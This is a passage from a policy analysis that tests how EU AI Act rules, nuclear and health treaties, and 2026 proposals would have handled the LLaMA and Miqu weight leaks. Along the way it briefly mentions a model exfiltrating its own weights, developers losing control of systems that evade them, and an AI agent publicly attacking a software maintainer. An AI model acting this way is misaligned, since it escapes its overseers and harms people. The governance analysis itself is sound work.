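If both models had been in scope and both companies had signed the Code, the next question would be whether someone allowed to hold the weights can commit a "cybersecurity breach" by sharing them. Under the Code's glossary, exfiltration occurs when the model itself or "an unauthorised actor" gains access to the weights in their "secure storage" or transfers them out of it.

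The LLaMA leaker's download was probably authorized, as under the American laws. Posting the files was a transfer that Meta's license did not allow, but a researcher's computer may not count as "secure storage". The definition fits better once Presser's script let strangers download the files from Meta's own servers. Meta might still have objected that the storage worked as designed, since it was meant to accept a valid link.

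For Miqu, the answer again depends on what the customer allowed. The definition fits much better if the employee copied the model from a restricted server than if they were free to keep it on a laptop.

Elsewhere the Code has terms that describe the leaks more accurately. Signatories promise to protect their models against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", and "unauthorised release" covers both cases. The term "insider threats" includes accidental leaks as well as hostile acts by people with access to sensitive resources. But the Code uses these terms for security measures, not for reporting. California's law has a similar mismatch.

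A regulator would probably still prevail if the leaked model were dangerous. In the glossary, "including" introduces examples, so an event could be a serious cybersecurity breach without being exfiltration. Under the Code, readers should also interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that had just lost control of a dangerous model would struggle to argue that the leaker was an authorized user.

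The breach must also be "serious", and the Code has no test for that. The best clue is that its security commitment exempts models weaker than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption doesn't apply to incident reports, but a company could reasonably cite it as evidence that a leak was not serious. Miqu might have qualified for it, since early testers disagreed about whether Miqu was better than Mixtral, which Mistral had already released openly. LLaMA probably would not have, because no openly downloadable model was clearly better in March 2023.

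### When the reports would have been due

The earliest public sign that Meta knew of the leak is the closing of the leaker's download link on March 5, 2023. For Mistral it is Mensch's post of January 31, 2024. If the five days had run from those dates, the reports would have been due as follows:

| | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest public sign of knowledge | March 5, 2023 | January 31, 2024 |
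| Initial report due | March 10, 2023 | February 5, 2024 |
| First update due, if the incident was unresolved | April 7, 2023 | March 4, 2024 |

The dates for the updates are based on each company filing its initial report on the last permitted day. Either company might have known about its leak earlier. If Meta had seen the first upload on March 2, its report would have been due on March 7. If Mistral had seen the Hugging Face page on January 26, its report would have been due on January 31, the day Mensch confirmed the leak. Meta's date could be a day later than in the table if the link closed automatically.

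The AI Office could have learned of each leak before receiving the company's report. By March 10, 2023, when Gerganov released llama.cpp, people had been sharing LLaMA for a week. Mistral's report would have come five days after its chief executive discussed the Miqu leak in public. The reports could still have included facts that neither company has published, such as when it discovered the leak and whether it had traced the file to a particular recipient.

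The later reports might have been more useful. If Meta had treated GitHub's removals on March 21, 2023, as its last corrective measure, its final report would have been due by May 20. That was 17 days before two US senators wrote to ask how the company had vetted researchers and tracked the model's spread. Mistral, which is not known to have taken any corrective measures after the leak, would have had to take some or keep sending updates every four weeks.

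### Who answers for a retrained model

Mistral had made Miqu by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The reporting duty falls on a model's provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. This rules out miqudev, who only uploaded the files, and the customer, as long as the customer wasn't marketing the model as its own.

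Whether Mistral was the provider depends on how much it had changed Llama 2. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the new version's provider only if it significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The accompanying numerical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes this test as an "indicative criterion", while the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as decisive.

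Llama 2's training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so a third is 2.8 × 10²³. At 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, Mistral would have passed that level by training on

(2.8 × 10²³) ÷ (4.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or about 670 billion. About 115 H100 processors could have done this in the 71 days between Llama 2's release and the end of Mistral's main training, if they achieved 40 percent of their rated speed. Mistral could plausibly have had that many, so Miqu might fall on either side of the line.

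artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed figures instead, a third of 10²³ FLOP for any general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. By the lower figure, Mistral would have become the provider after only about 80 billion tokens. The fixed figures make most sense for a company that cannot find out how much compute the original took, and Meta had published what Mistral needed to estimate it.

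The broader test suggests that Mistral was Miqu's provider. People compared Miqu with GPT-4 on some benchmarks, which suggests a significant gain in capabilities over Llama 2. It is hard to see who else the provider could be, since Meta was the provider of Llama 2 but had no part in the retraining.

The law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains that a quantized, or compressed, version keeps the training compute of the model it came from. Mistral therefore could not have avoided the rules on the grounds that only quantized copies had leaked.

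The same fraction could leave a gap for much larger models. Suppose a company licenses a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, retrains it with another 5 × 10²⁴, and an employee leaks the result. The retraining took a sixth of the original compute, so the company would probably not be a provider and would have no duty to report. The original developer would have to report the leak if it counted as an incident involving its own model, but only after hearing about it. The Code reduces this problem by asking signatories to make it easy for companies that modify their models to report incidents to the signatory or directly to the AI Office. If the retraining had taken more than a third of the original compute, the company that did it would normally have had all the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk.

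### From Brussels to other governments

The United States would have had an interest in both reports, because Meta is American and so is Hugging Face, which hosted copies of both models. But a report under the Act goes to the AI Office, and possibly to authorities in member states. The US government would have received nothing unless Meta, the Commission or a member state had chosen to tell it.

Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission and member states "may exchange" confidential information with regulators in countries outside the Union. The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements, and the other country must have signed a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The Commission or a member state would therefore have to decide that information about a leak was worth sharing. The other country would also need a suitable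 regulator and an arrangement already in place, because a torrent would spread long before one could be negotiated.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* also preserves the authorities' existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. This could let the Commission warn another government that a model had leaked without passing on trade secrets, but doesn't require it to. Security concerns could also count against sharing, because the European Commission's *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists public and national security among the interests that confidentiality should protect.

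Elsewhere in the Act, the 2026 amendments require the AI Office to pass on some reports. When it receives a report of a serious incident involving certain high-risk AI systems, it must promptly send the relevant information to the authority in the provider's member state. This duty doesn't cover general-purpose models as such, or require the Office to inform countries outside the Union. The chairs of the Code's safety and security chapter urged the Office to use what it learns from companies to work much more actively with other countries, but they could only recommend this. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether to share a report, so the Commission would not have had to tell the US government about either leak by any particular date.

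## The leaks under rules modelled on nuclear and health treaties

The American and European rules mostly govern what a company tells its own authorities. Governments have much longer experience of warning each other about nuclear accidents, stolen nuclear material and outbreaks of disease. Three treaty texts set out when governments must give these warnings. None of them applies to AI, but they can serve as templates if one replaces the hazard with an AI model's weights and keeps the rest of the wording.

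States adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The agency is an intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Article 5 of the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) covers stolen nuclear material. The International Health Regulations require most countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the amended text, which WHO lists as current since September 19, 2025. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the accident convention and the Health Regulations among existing treaties.

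| | Accident convention | Article 5 on stolen material | Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | Theft, robbery or other unlawful taking, or a credible threat of it | Two yes answers to four questions, or one case of a listed disease |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | As soon as possible | 24 hours after an assessment, which should take at most 48 |
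| Recipient | States that may be physically affected, and the IAEA | States that appear to be concerned, and the IAEA where appropriate | WHO |

Rules modelled on the health rules would have required a government to report both leaks. Rules modelled on the accident convention would probably have required it to report neither. Under rules modelled on Article 5, whether it had to report them depends on whether copying a file counts as taking it.

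### A release that crosses a border

The accident convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A version for leaks would replace "radioactive material" with "model weights" and omit "radiological".

The word "accident" fits the leaks awkwardly, because both leakers apparently meant to share the files, and people don't usually call a deliberate act an accident. But the developers did not plan either release, and the test is only interesting if that is enough for a leak to count as an accident.

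The rest of the scope is broad. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity of the state or of a company or person under its jurisdiction. The list covers reactors but also the storage and use of radioisotopes in medicine, industry and research. A similar list for AI would cover a researcher's copy of LLaMA and a customer's copy of Mistral's model, as well as the developers' own servers. The nuclear list sets no minimum size, whereas the American laws have compute thresholds that excluded both models.

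The border test excludes some nuclear accidents, because released material may never leave the site or the country, but it would exclude almost no published files. LLaMA's weights were available worldwide as soon as the torrent appeared, and the convention covers releases that "may" cross a border, so nobody would have had to find a foreign downloader first. Miqu came from a French company and appeared on an American website. It would be unclear whether a leak met the test only if the leaker gave the file to a single person in the same country.

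The duty to notify therefore depends on significance, which the convention doesn't define. It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't say who decides, so the notifying state would have to judge first. Officials can at least measure radiation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. It adds that an inspector can check physical material without being as capable as the inspected party, but must be as capable to check capabilities.

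*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that independent evaluations can show how far a model increases the biological or cyber capabilities of malicious users, so governments need not rely on speculation. Such evaluations would help if a model had been properly tested before it leaked, but they would have helped less on LLaMA's first weekend, when users underrated the model.

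The word "could" sets a low bar, and an American official might have found the LLaMA leak significant because nobody yet knew what the model could do. But its foreseeable uses were spam, fraud and abuse, which are mostly matters for national police. The LLaMA leak probably did not meet the bar, though a government could have defended either answer. The Miqu leak more clearly did not, since Mixtral was already free to download.

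A test this vague also makes it easier for a government to stay silent. If another state objected, the two would first consult. If they still disagreed after a year, either could take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them had opted out of that procedure when it joined.

### What "forthwith" would have required

If the leaks had been significant, the state would have had to notify "forthwith". The convention sets no deadline in hours and does not state which event starts the period. It also puts no duty on companies, so the American government would have depended on Meta or the press to learn of the LLaMA leak. Reporters were writing about that leak by March 6, 2023, but the date the executive branch found out is not public. For Miqu, France could have read Mensch's post on January 31, 2024.

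Each state must keep a contact point available at all times. This could have mattered for LLaMA, which spread over a weekend. Ortega's proposal for an American incident agency includes similar contact points at companies and a 24-hour telephone line, like the one for reporting emergencies to the US nuclear regulator.

The first notice can be brief: what happened, when, and "where appropriate" exactly where. More detail must follow promptly, but only as far as the state has it, and an assumed cause will do. Most of these details have rough equivalents in the LLaMA leak:

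| Information about a nuclear accident | Equivalent for LLaMA |
|---|---|
| Cause, assumed or established | Someone with a download link shared the files |
| Nature and quantity of the release | Four models, 235 gigabytes |
| Weather forecasts and monitoring results | New mirrors, and how many computers were sharing the torrent |
| Protective measures | Closing the link and asking hosts to remove copies |
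| Expected behavior over time | Copies persist and soon run on cheaper hardware |

Outsiders had worked out nearly all of this within about a week, so a government could have sent a useful account without waiting for Meta's investigation. The exact location is more delicate, because although neighbors need it to know where a reactor's cloud is coming from, anyone notified of a leak could use it to get the file. The phrase "where appropriate" would let a government leave out the link, and the government could also mark later details as confidential.

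Deciding which states to notify would be harder. The convention directs notice to states that "are or may be physically affected", which for fallout depends on distance and wind. A leaked file does not physically affect any country, so the phrase covers no state if read literally, and nearly every state if "physically" is ignored. A state may notify the others directly or through the IAEA, which must then pass the notice on at once to its members and the other parties. Governments have no equivalent agency for AI, so the United States would have had to contact perhaps 190 governments itself.

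Two states might have had to give notice of the Miqu leak: France, where Mistral is based, and the customer's country, if that was a different one. Either could also have reported the leak without deciding whether it was significant, because the convention lets states report other accidents voluntarily, though a government doesn't need a treaty to do that.

### Copying without taking

Article 5 of the physical protection convention covers deliberate acts, so the leakers' intent would not exclude the leaks. It requires a state to inform others of any "theft, robbery or other unlawful taking" of nuclear material, whether or not the incident is significant. If the article applied to model weights instead of nuclear material, it would cover even the smallest model. The convention lets a state exempt nuclear material from its domestic protection rules because of the material's nature, quantity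 or attractiveness to thieves, but that exemption does not extend to Article 5.

Nuclear operators keep accounts of their material partly so that they will notice if any goes missing. Similar accounts would not have revealed the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, because Meta and Mistral still had all their weights. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), one limit of the nuclear comparison is that once someone has access to weights, no physical constraint like those on fissile material restricts copying.

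If copying can count as taking, someone must still have made a copy unlawfully. As under the American and European rules, the LLaMA leaker's own download was probably authorized, and posting the files was giving rather than taking. The strangers who used the leaker's link come closest to taking the files, since they got them directly from the owner. For Miqu, the answer again depends on what the customer allowed its staff to do.

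Article 7 of the convention, which lists crimes that states must punish, names embezzlement and fraudulent obtaining separately from theft and robbery. Embezzlement, the abuse of one's possession of another's property, describes the position of both leakers quite well. Article 5 doesn't name it, though "any other unlawful taking" is broad enough to cover a technician who walks off with uranium in their care. It is much harder to read that phrase as covering someone who makes a copy and leaves the original in place.

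Article 7 also covers unlawful "transfer", the word that best describes both leaks, but only where the transfer causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. As in California's law and the European code, the word appears in a provision that does not trigger a report. Article 7 does, however, cover harm that is only likely, which the American laws exclude by using the phrase "results in".

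Article 5 also covers a "credible threat" of a taking. While the leaker's link still worked, anyone who opened the right file in the torrent could have downloaded LLaMA from Meta. An official who knew this could have sent a notice without proving that any stranger had used the link.

If the provision did apply, the state would have to inform those states "which appear to it to be concerned" as soon as possible. This lets the notifying government choose whom to tell. For Miqu, that is more useful than the accident convention's rule, because France could have notified countries that were able to act. It could have told the customer's country, if that was abroad, because police there could investigate the employee. It could also have told the United States, whose authorities could approach Hugging Face.

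For LLaMA, the obvious state to notify was the leaker's country. Until Meta had identified the leaker, the American government might have concluded that the leak concerned no particular state, or that it concerned all of them. A strict reading of the rules would have allowed the government to notify no one.

Much of the cooperation that Article 5 requires would have been pointless, because states must help to recover stolen material and ensure its return, and returning a copied file leaves every other copy in place. The duty to exchange information to protect threatened material is more useful, since a warning might have led other researchers or customers to secure their copies. The convention's secrecy rules are also sensible. A state that receives information in confidence needs the sender's consent to pass it on, and no state has to disclose information if doing so would break its own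 law or endanger its security. For a leak that few people know about, a confidential message to two or three governments would be safer than a notice to all of them.

### Four questions about each leak

The Health Regulations have a much broader trigger. They cover an "event", meaning an outbreak or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", whatever its origin. Nobody has to decide whether the event was an accident or a theft, or whether the person responsible had permission.

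States assess events within their territory with a flowchart in Annex 2. A single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza or SARS requires notice without further analysis. For other events of possible international concern, officials answer four questions, and two yes answers require notice. Non-binding guidance in the annex helps with each answer. Applied to the leaks, with harm from AI in place of disease, the results are:

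| Question | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? | Probably not | Probably not |

Under the guidance on seriousness, an event can qualify as a significant risk even if there have been few cases or none, which is the opposite of the American harm condition. It can also qualify if a country needs outside help, for instance because its surveillance system is too poor to detect new cases in time. On a literal reading, the LLaMA leak might meet this second criterion, because nobody had a way of detecting misuse of the model. But other governments couldn't detect it either, so their help would have changed little.

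Both leaks were unusual. LLaMA was the first known case of its kind. Miqu came ten months later by a new route, and outsiders could not identify its source for several days. The guidance counts an unknown source or route as unusual. Both leaks also clearly spread internationally.

The guidance on trade restrictions produces odd results. One sign it lists is that the event has led to "requests for more information by foreign officials or international media". Reporters were questioning Meta within days, so the fourth answer for LLaMA might become yes, although there is no evidence that anyone was considering restrictions. Another sign is that the source may be exported goods, but the Regulations define goods as tangible products, which excludes a download.

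None of this affects the outcome, because the second and third answers already require notice. The health template therefore requires notice of both leaks even if everyone agrees that they were harmless. This breadth is also its main weakness. Even a leaked hobby project would require notice, because almost any published leak risks spreading across borders and, while leaks remain rare, almost any will be unusual.

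Two things would limit unnecessary notifications. First, an event must create a potential for disease, which the Regulations define as an illness or condition that presents or could present significant harm. The AI version of this requirement would exclude the hobby project, though a reluctant government might have tried to use it to exclude LLaMA too. Second, if leaks became common, they would no longer count as novel, and officials would have to notify only if they found the impact serious or expected restrictions.

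A notice also doesn't commit anyone to treating the leak as a crisis. Under the WHO's rules, states must report events that "may" be a public health emergency of international concern, and the Director-General decides separately whether they are. To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through international spread and potentially require a coordinated response. Neither leak would plausibly have met that standard.

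### A list of the worst cases

Gomez and colleagues take the four diseases that always require notice as their clearest precedent for reporting weight exfiltration before any harm occurs. The precedent supports early reporting, but it less clearly supports reporting every exfiltration, because the list contains only diseases that doctors already know to be dangerous, not every microbe that escapes from a laboratory.

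A closer equivalent would be a list of models, or of abilities that tests have shown a model to have. It could cover a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, or one as capable of cyberattacks as Claude Mythos. Governments would then not need to debate novelty or seriousness after a leak, because they would have settled both in advance. Neither LLaMA nor Miqu belonged on such a list, and Miqu could hardly have been on any list because the public did not know it existed.

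### Forty-eight hours and then twenty-four

The Regulations expect each state to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours of receiving them at the national level. The state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. If a report on LLaMA had reached an American authority on Monday, March 6, 2023, when Meta was requesting takedowns, the assessment would have been due on Wednesday and the notice on Thursday, March 9. If France had first learned of Miqu from Mensch's post on January 31, 2024, its notice would have been due by February 3.

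These are the maximum times if everyone works on schedule. The 48 hours appear in an annex on the capacities that states must maintain, while the 24 hours run from the assessment. A slow assessment would therefore delay the notice, much as a slow investigation could under one reading of New York's law. Sometimes there is too little information about an event to apply the flowchart, as with Miqu before Mistral commented. In such cases, the 2024 amendments say that a state "should" keep the WHO advised, where the earlier text said only that it "may".

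Territory causes the same problem here as jurisdiction did under other rules, because an event must occur within a state's territory and neither leaker's location is public. The Regulations also require a state, as far as practicable, to tell the WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk outside its territory, as shown by exported or imported cases or contaminated goods. If copies of the weights counted as cases, any country where people were downloading them would have had to report. That might have produced dozens of notices about one torrent, but the first warning would not have depended on the developer's government.

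### When the first report comes from a forum

Both leaks were public before the developers commented on them. Of the three templates, only the Health Regulations have a procedure for events that become public before they are officially reported. The WHO may consider reports from unofficial sources. After assessing one, it passes the information to the state where the event is allegedly happening and asks for verification. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or acknowledge the request, and must provide whatever information it has.

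If a similar body had existed for AI in January 2024, it could have asked France about the model linked on 4chan by Sunday, January 28. The model was strong and of unknown origin, and it used Mistral's prompt format. A request that day would have called for a reply by Monday, two days before Mensch's post. French officials could have phoned Mistral to ask whether the model was its own and whether it had meant to publish it. The body might also have asked the United States, because the upload was on an American site, but only Mistral knew the answers.

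Verification could have been even more useful for LLaMA, but only if someone had been watching closely. By Friday, March 3, the torrent was on 4chan and a proposed change on Meta's GitHub page linked to it. A verification request that afternoon would have required the United States to reply by Saturday afternoon, before Presser announced the leaker's link late that evening. If the request had led Meta to examine the torrent, Meta might have disabled the link before thousands of people read about it, though the torrent would have kept working.

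A body that relied on news reports would have acted later. Working from Monday's article in Analytics India Magazine, it could have had a reply by Tuesday, March 7, when Meta was still refusing to confirm the leak to reporters. The American government could have answered that it was looking into the matter, since the duty covers only information it has.

Under the Regulations, the WHO must also offer to help the state assess the event. If the state declines, the WHO should share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it, while taking the reluctant state's views into account. Here too, the 2024 amendments replaced "may" with "should".

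The WHO normally keeps a state's notification from other governments unless that state agrees. The exceptions include confirmed international spread and evidence that the nature of the agent makes controls unlikely to work. A torrent would meet both conditions within a day, so the AI body could have warned every government without waiting for permission, though it would still have had to consult the state concerned. It could also have spoken publicly once other information was out and people needed an authoritative account. A short statement on January 30, 2024, that Miqu was a leak would have provided that account.

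### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Most published comparisons with nuclear governance concern the IAEA's inspections rather than its accident convention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The recurring objections to the analogy are that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies lead AI development, AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and governments lack the shared view of the danger that they had after Hiroshima.

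The objection about companies is weak against a notification duty, because the accident convention already covers legal entities under a state's jurisdiction. A domestic rule requiring those entities to report is still missing.

The difficulty of monitoring is a stronger objection, and the usual replies to it do not help with leaks. Hatz reports Baker's argument that verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that developing a leading model takes expensive equipment and a lot of energy, even if the trained model is intangible. But a leak involves the trained model, which can be copied without special equipment. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites, recognize that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

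A public leak is in one way easier for foreign governments to check than a nuclear accident, because they can download the leaked weights instead of needing access to a damaged reactor. A theft that stays secret is still hard to check, because there is no public file to download and the developer may not know that anyone has copied the weights.

Critics also doubt that states would comply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that international agreements on dual-use technology are hard to enforce when tensions are high, and that AI develops faster than diplomacy moves. But governments can agree quickly on a short duty to warn, at least after a disaster. The accident convention took effect on October 27, 1986, a month after its adoption, because it needed the consent of only three states. It is less certain that governments would honor such a duty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, critics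 complained of poor compliance with the Health Regulations, which were already binding.

Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, as Hatz summarizes it, found that sharing information about complex technologies takes a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing something sensitive. Warning other states about leaked weights carries a risk that a fallout warning does not, because news of an obscure leak could send a rival's intelligence service looking for the file. This risk hardly mattered for LLaMA or Miqu, which anyone could find, but for a dangerous model on a little-known server it would favor notifying Article 5's short list of concerned states over a general broadcast.

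Hatz's main reply to the critics is that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear rule won't work is instructive. The two leaks modestly support this. A drafter who copied the nuclear texts would find that the border test excludes almost nothing, that "taking" does not cover copying a file, and that nobody can return a copied file.

### Where leaks differ from outbreaks

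The health comparison fits the spread of weights better than the nuclear one. An infected person can pass on a disease without losing it, just as someone who downloads a torrent shares pieces of the file with others and keeps a full copy. Copies also change as they spread, as with Miqu's quantized versions and merges.

The comparison with disease fits harm much less well. A virus makes people ill without anyone intending it, and doctors can count the patients who come to clinics. A copied model does nothing until someone runs it, and the victim of a fraudulent email has no symptom that identifies LLaMA as the source. After notifying the WHO, a state must keep sending case numbers, deaths and laboratory results. The closest figures for a leak are download counts, which show how many people might have a copy but very little about what they do with it.

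Radioactive material decays, and the Director-General can declare a health emergency over, but leaked copies of model weights can stay online for years. An AI version of either regime would need its own rule for when the updates could stop.

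## The leaks under two 2026 proposals for alerting other governments

Nuclear and health treaties need rewording before they can apply to model weights, but two proposals from 2026 were written for AI. Both treat stolen weights as something governments should tell each other about. Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed a voluntary channel through which the United States and China would warn each other. Neither proposal, on its most natural reading, would have led to a warning about LLaMA or Miqu.

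### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The framework is a flowchart. An official takes an incident through the criteria in order, and each answer either settles the outcome or leads to the next criterion. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" that the incident needs no international response. In a longer companion paper, Gomez and colleagues give the full wording, which comes to roughly this:

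| Criterion | What the official asks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI present in the causal chain? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude the domain, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Has AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone exfiltrated dangerous weights, or has a developer lost control of a system? | If so, escalate |
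| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? | If so, add up the harm |
| 5a. Harm | Has harm occurred in any of ten categories, from physical injury to loss of privacy? | If not, go to 6 |
| 5b. Severity | Has any category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Does the incident's spread across borders call for international coordination? | If so, escalate; in milder cases, alert |
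| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Did people narrowly avert severe harm from a failure that other systems may share? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

Only the third criterion escalates an incident before anyone has confirmed harm. It is modeled on the list of diseases that states must always report to the WHO. The framework has no compute threshold, so unlike the American and European rules, it doesn't exclude LLaMA and Miqu for their size. The criteria also don't specify a deadline or a recipient for notices. They would have to be built into another agreement before a government had to notify anyone.

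### What the ten test cases covered

The authors took ten incidents through the flowchart. Five ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard:

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severity |
| xAI's Grok makes sexualized images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Spread |
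| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Spread |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot; AI use is unconfirmed | Discard | Cause |
| An army reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert police about a user who later attacks a school | Discard | Cause |
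| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign | Escalate | Severity |
| Russian-linked websites seed AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Severity |

No incident in the list is a leak of weights, and none escalated under the third criterion. (The shorter paper describes the espionage case as an immediate escalation, but the step-by-step record in the companion paper shows that it escalated on severity instead.) The criterion applied only in hypothetical versions of the incidents. For instance, the ricin plot would have escalated at once if an AI had helped to make the ricin. The case for escalating stolen weights before they cause harm therefore rests on argument, and the tests neither confirm nor contradict it.

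The paper's argument starts from "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers can see weights leave but not the harm that follows. It therefore counts triggers that wait for confirmed harm among four design patterns that make existing rules miss incidents. It also argues that reporting should be mandatory because developers have the least institutional incentive to report what they see. The paper sometimes lists property damage among the harms that make exfiltration reportable under California's law, but the enacted text does not. The trigger is therefore even narrower than the paper suggests, which strengthens its argument.

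They also acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might answer some of the questions differently. The two leaks illustrate this at the first step.

### Whether a leaked model is a cause

A person leaked the weights of each model, and neither model took any action itself. An official who read the first criterion strictly would therefore discard both leaks before reaching the criterion about exfiltration.

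The criterion asks whether an AI system was "a causal factor" and doesn't address incidents in which the AI system is itself taken. Two of the test cases are similar, but they suggest opposite answers. In one, a school shooting, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations. The case was discarded because the AI was a possible means of detection and not part of the causal chain. A model whose files are copied seems even further from being a cause.

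In the Moltbook case, security researchers got into the exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The exposure was an ordinary security failure found by humans, but the authors still accepted the case, with low to medium confidence. They noted that it lay on the boundary between an AI incident and a cybersecurity incident. The tokens could have given an intruder control of other people's AI agents, so any serious harm would have come about through AI, as it would with leaked weights.

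Another test the paper discusses, from the AI Incident Database, is whether the event would have happened without AI. Both leaks pass, since nobody can leak a model that doesn't exist. But the theft of a robot vacuum cleaner from a shop would pass for the same reason, so the test can't be meant to count every event in which the thing stolen is an AI system.

The framework's purpose is a better guide. Weights can most obviously get out through human theft or insider carelessness. If the first criterion excluded all these cases, the exfiltration question would apply only when an AI system stole the weights, and the separate question about loss of control already covers much of that. The paper also recommends immediate escalation when frontier weights are exfiltrated, and it doesn't limit this by who took them. Human thefts were almost certainly meant to reach the third criterion.

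An official working quickly from the flowchart might still get this wrong. The framework's safeguard for doubtful cases is to keep an incident provisionally when confidence about AI's role is low. But the authors discarded the ricin plot even though nobody had established whether AI was involved, and asked whether the framework needed a "hold for investigation" status. It would be safer to ask whether AI caused the incident or was its target, or to put the exfiltration question first.

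### Four wordings of the immediate trigger

If an assessment of the leaks reaches the third criterion, the result depends on which version of it the official is using. The flowchart lists only "weight exfiltration". *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary for general readers, in effect does the same. The full criterion also requires that the model's "unmitigated capabilities", meaning what it can do without its safeguards, pose a "significant uplift in misuse risk", and that nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained.

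| Wording | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| "Weight exfiltration" (flowchart and summary) | Escalate, if posting licensed files counts | Escalate, on the same condition |
| Frontier weights, containment unconfirmed (recommendation) | Arguable | No |
| Significant uplift in misuse risk, containment unconfirmed (full criterion) | Probably not | No |
| Developer cannot intervene in, correct or shut down a system (loss of control) | Escalate, read literally | Escalate, read literally |

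The full criterion should apply, because the shorter phrases are labels for it. Neither leak could be contained, so the result depends on uplift. The framework does not specify what a leaked model should be compared with. LLaMA gave a fraudster some uplift over GPT-3, which customers could use only through OpenAI's own service, because nobody was monitoring how LLaMA was used. But that was hardly the catastrophic uplift for which the framework reserves immediate escalation. Miqu offered little that a fraudster couldn't already get from Mixtral.

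The last row of the table is the result of a drafting accident. One version of the question about loss of control is whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system. Meta could not shut down the leaked copies of LLaMA, so the answer is yes. It would also be yes for every open-weight release, including Llama 2, which Meta published on purpose. A second version, elsewhere in the companion paper, requires that the system has "evaded the control" of its developer. This narrower version is surely the intended one, and LLaMA does not meet it.

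### The leaks at the later criteria

Since the full trigger probably excludes both models, the official would then look for a pattern. The framework groups incidents with a shared technical cause if they fall within about 30 days of each other. It allows 60 days for a shared context and 90 for a shared capability. The two leaks shared a context, because each developer had given its weights to outsiders and relied on them not to pass the files on. But the leaks were about 330 days apart, so the official would have assessed Miqu alone. The framework had a similar difficulty with the Russian campaign, where a chain of related incidents breaks if one of them comes too late. Weight leaks are rare, so the periods for grouping them would need to be years long.

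Neither leak would have been severe enough to escalate. The racist output from the Discord bot running LLaMA counts as toxic content but is far below level 4. The bot's operator also said he had obtained the model legitimately.

The criterion on spread is harder to apply. It covers harm that has occurred in two or more countries or, failing that, harm that is still "propagating or accumulating". The weights were certainly propagating, and the companion paper gives weight exfiltration as an example of what it calls capability propagation, the spread of an ability to do harm beyond its original setting. If every copy counts as harm, both leaks escalate, because the files had crossed borders and containing them would have required action abroad. For example, removing Miqu, a French company's model, from Hugging Face would have required an American company's help. The wording better fits a second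 reading, in which harm means that someone has suffered. Under that reading, neither leak had documented harm that was still spreading, and the assessment continues.

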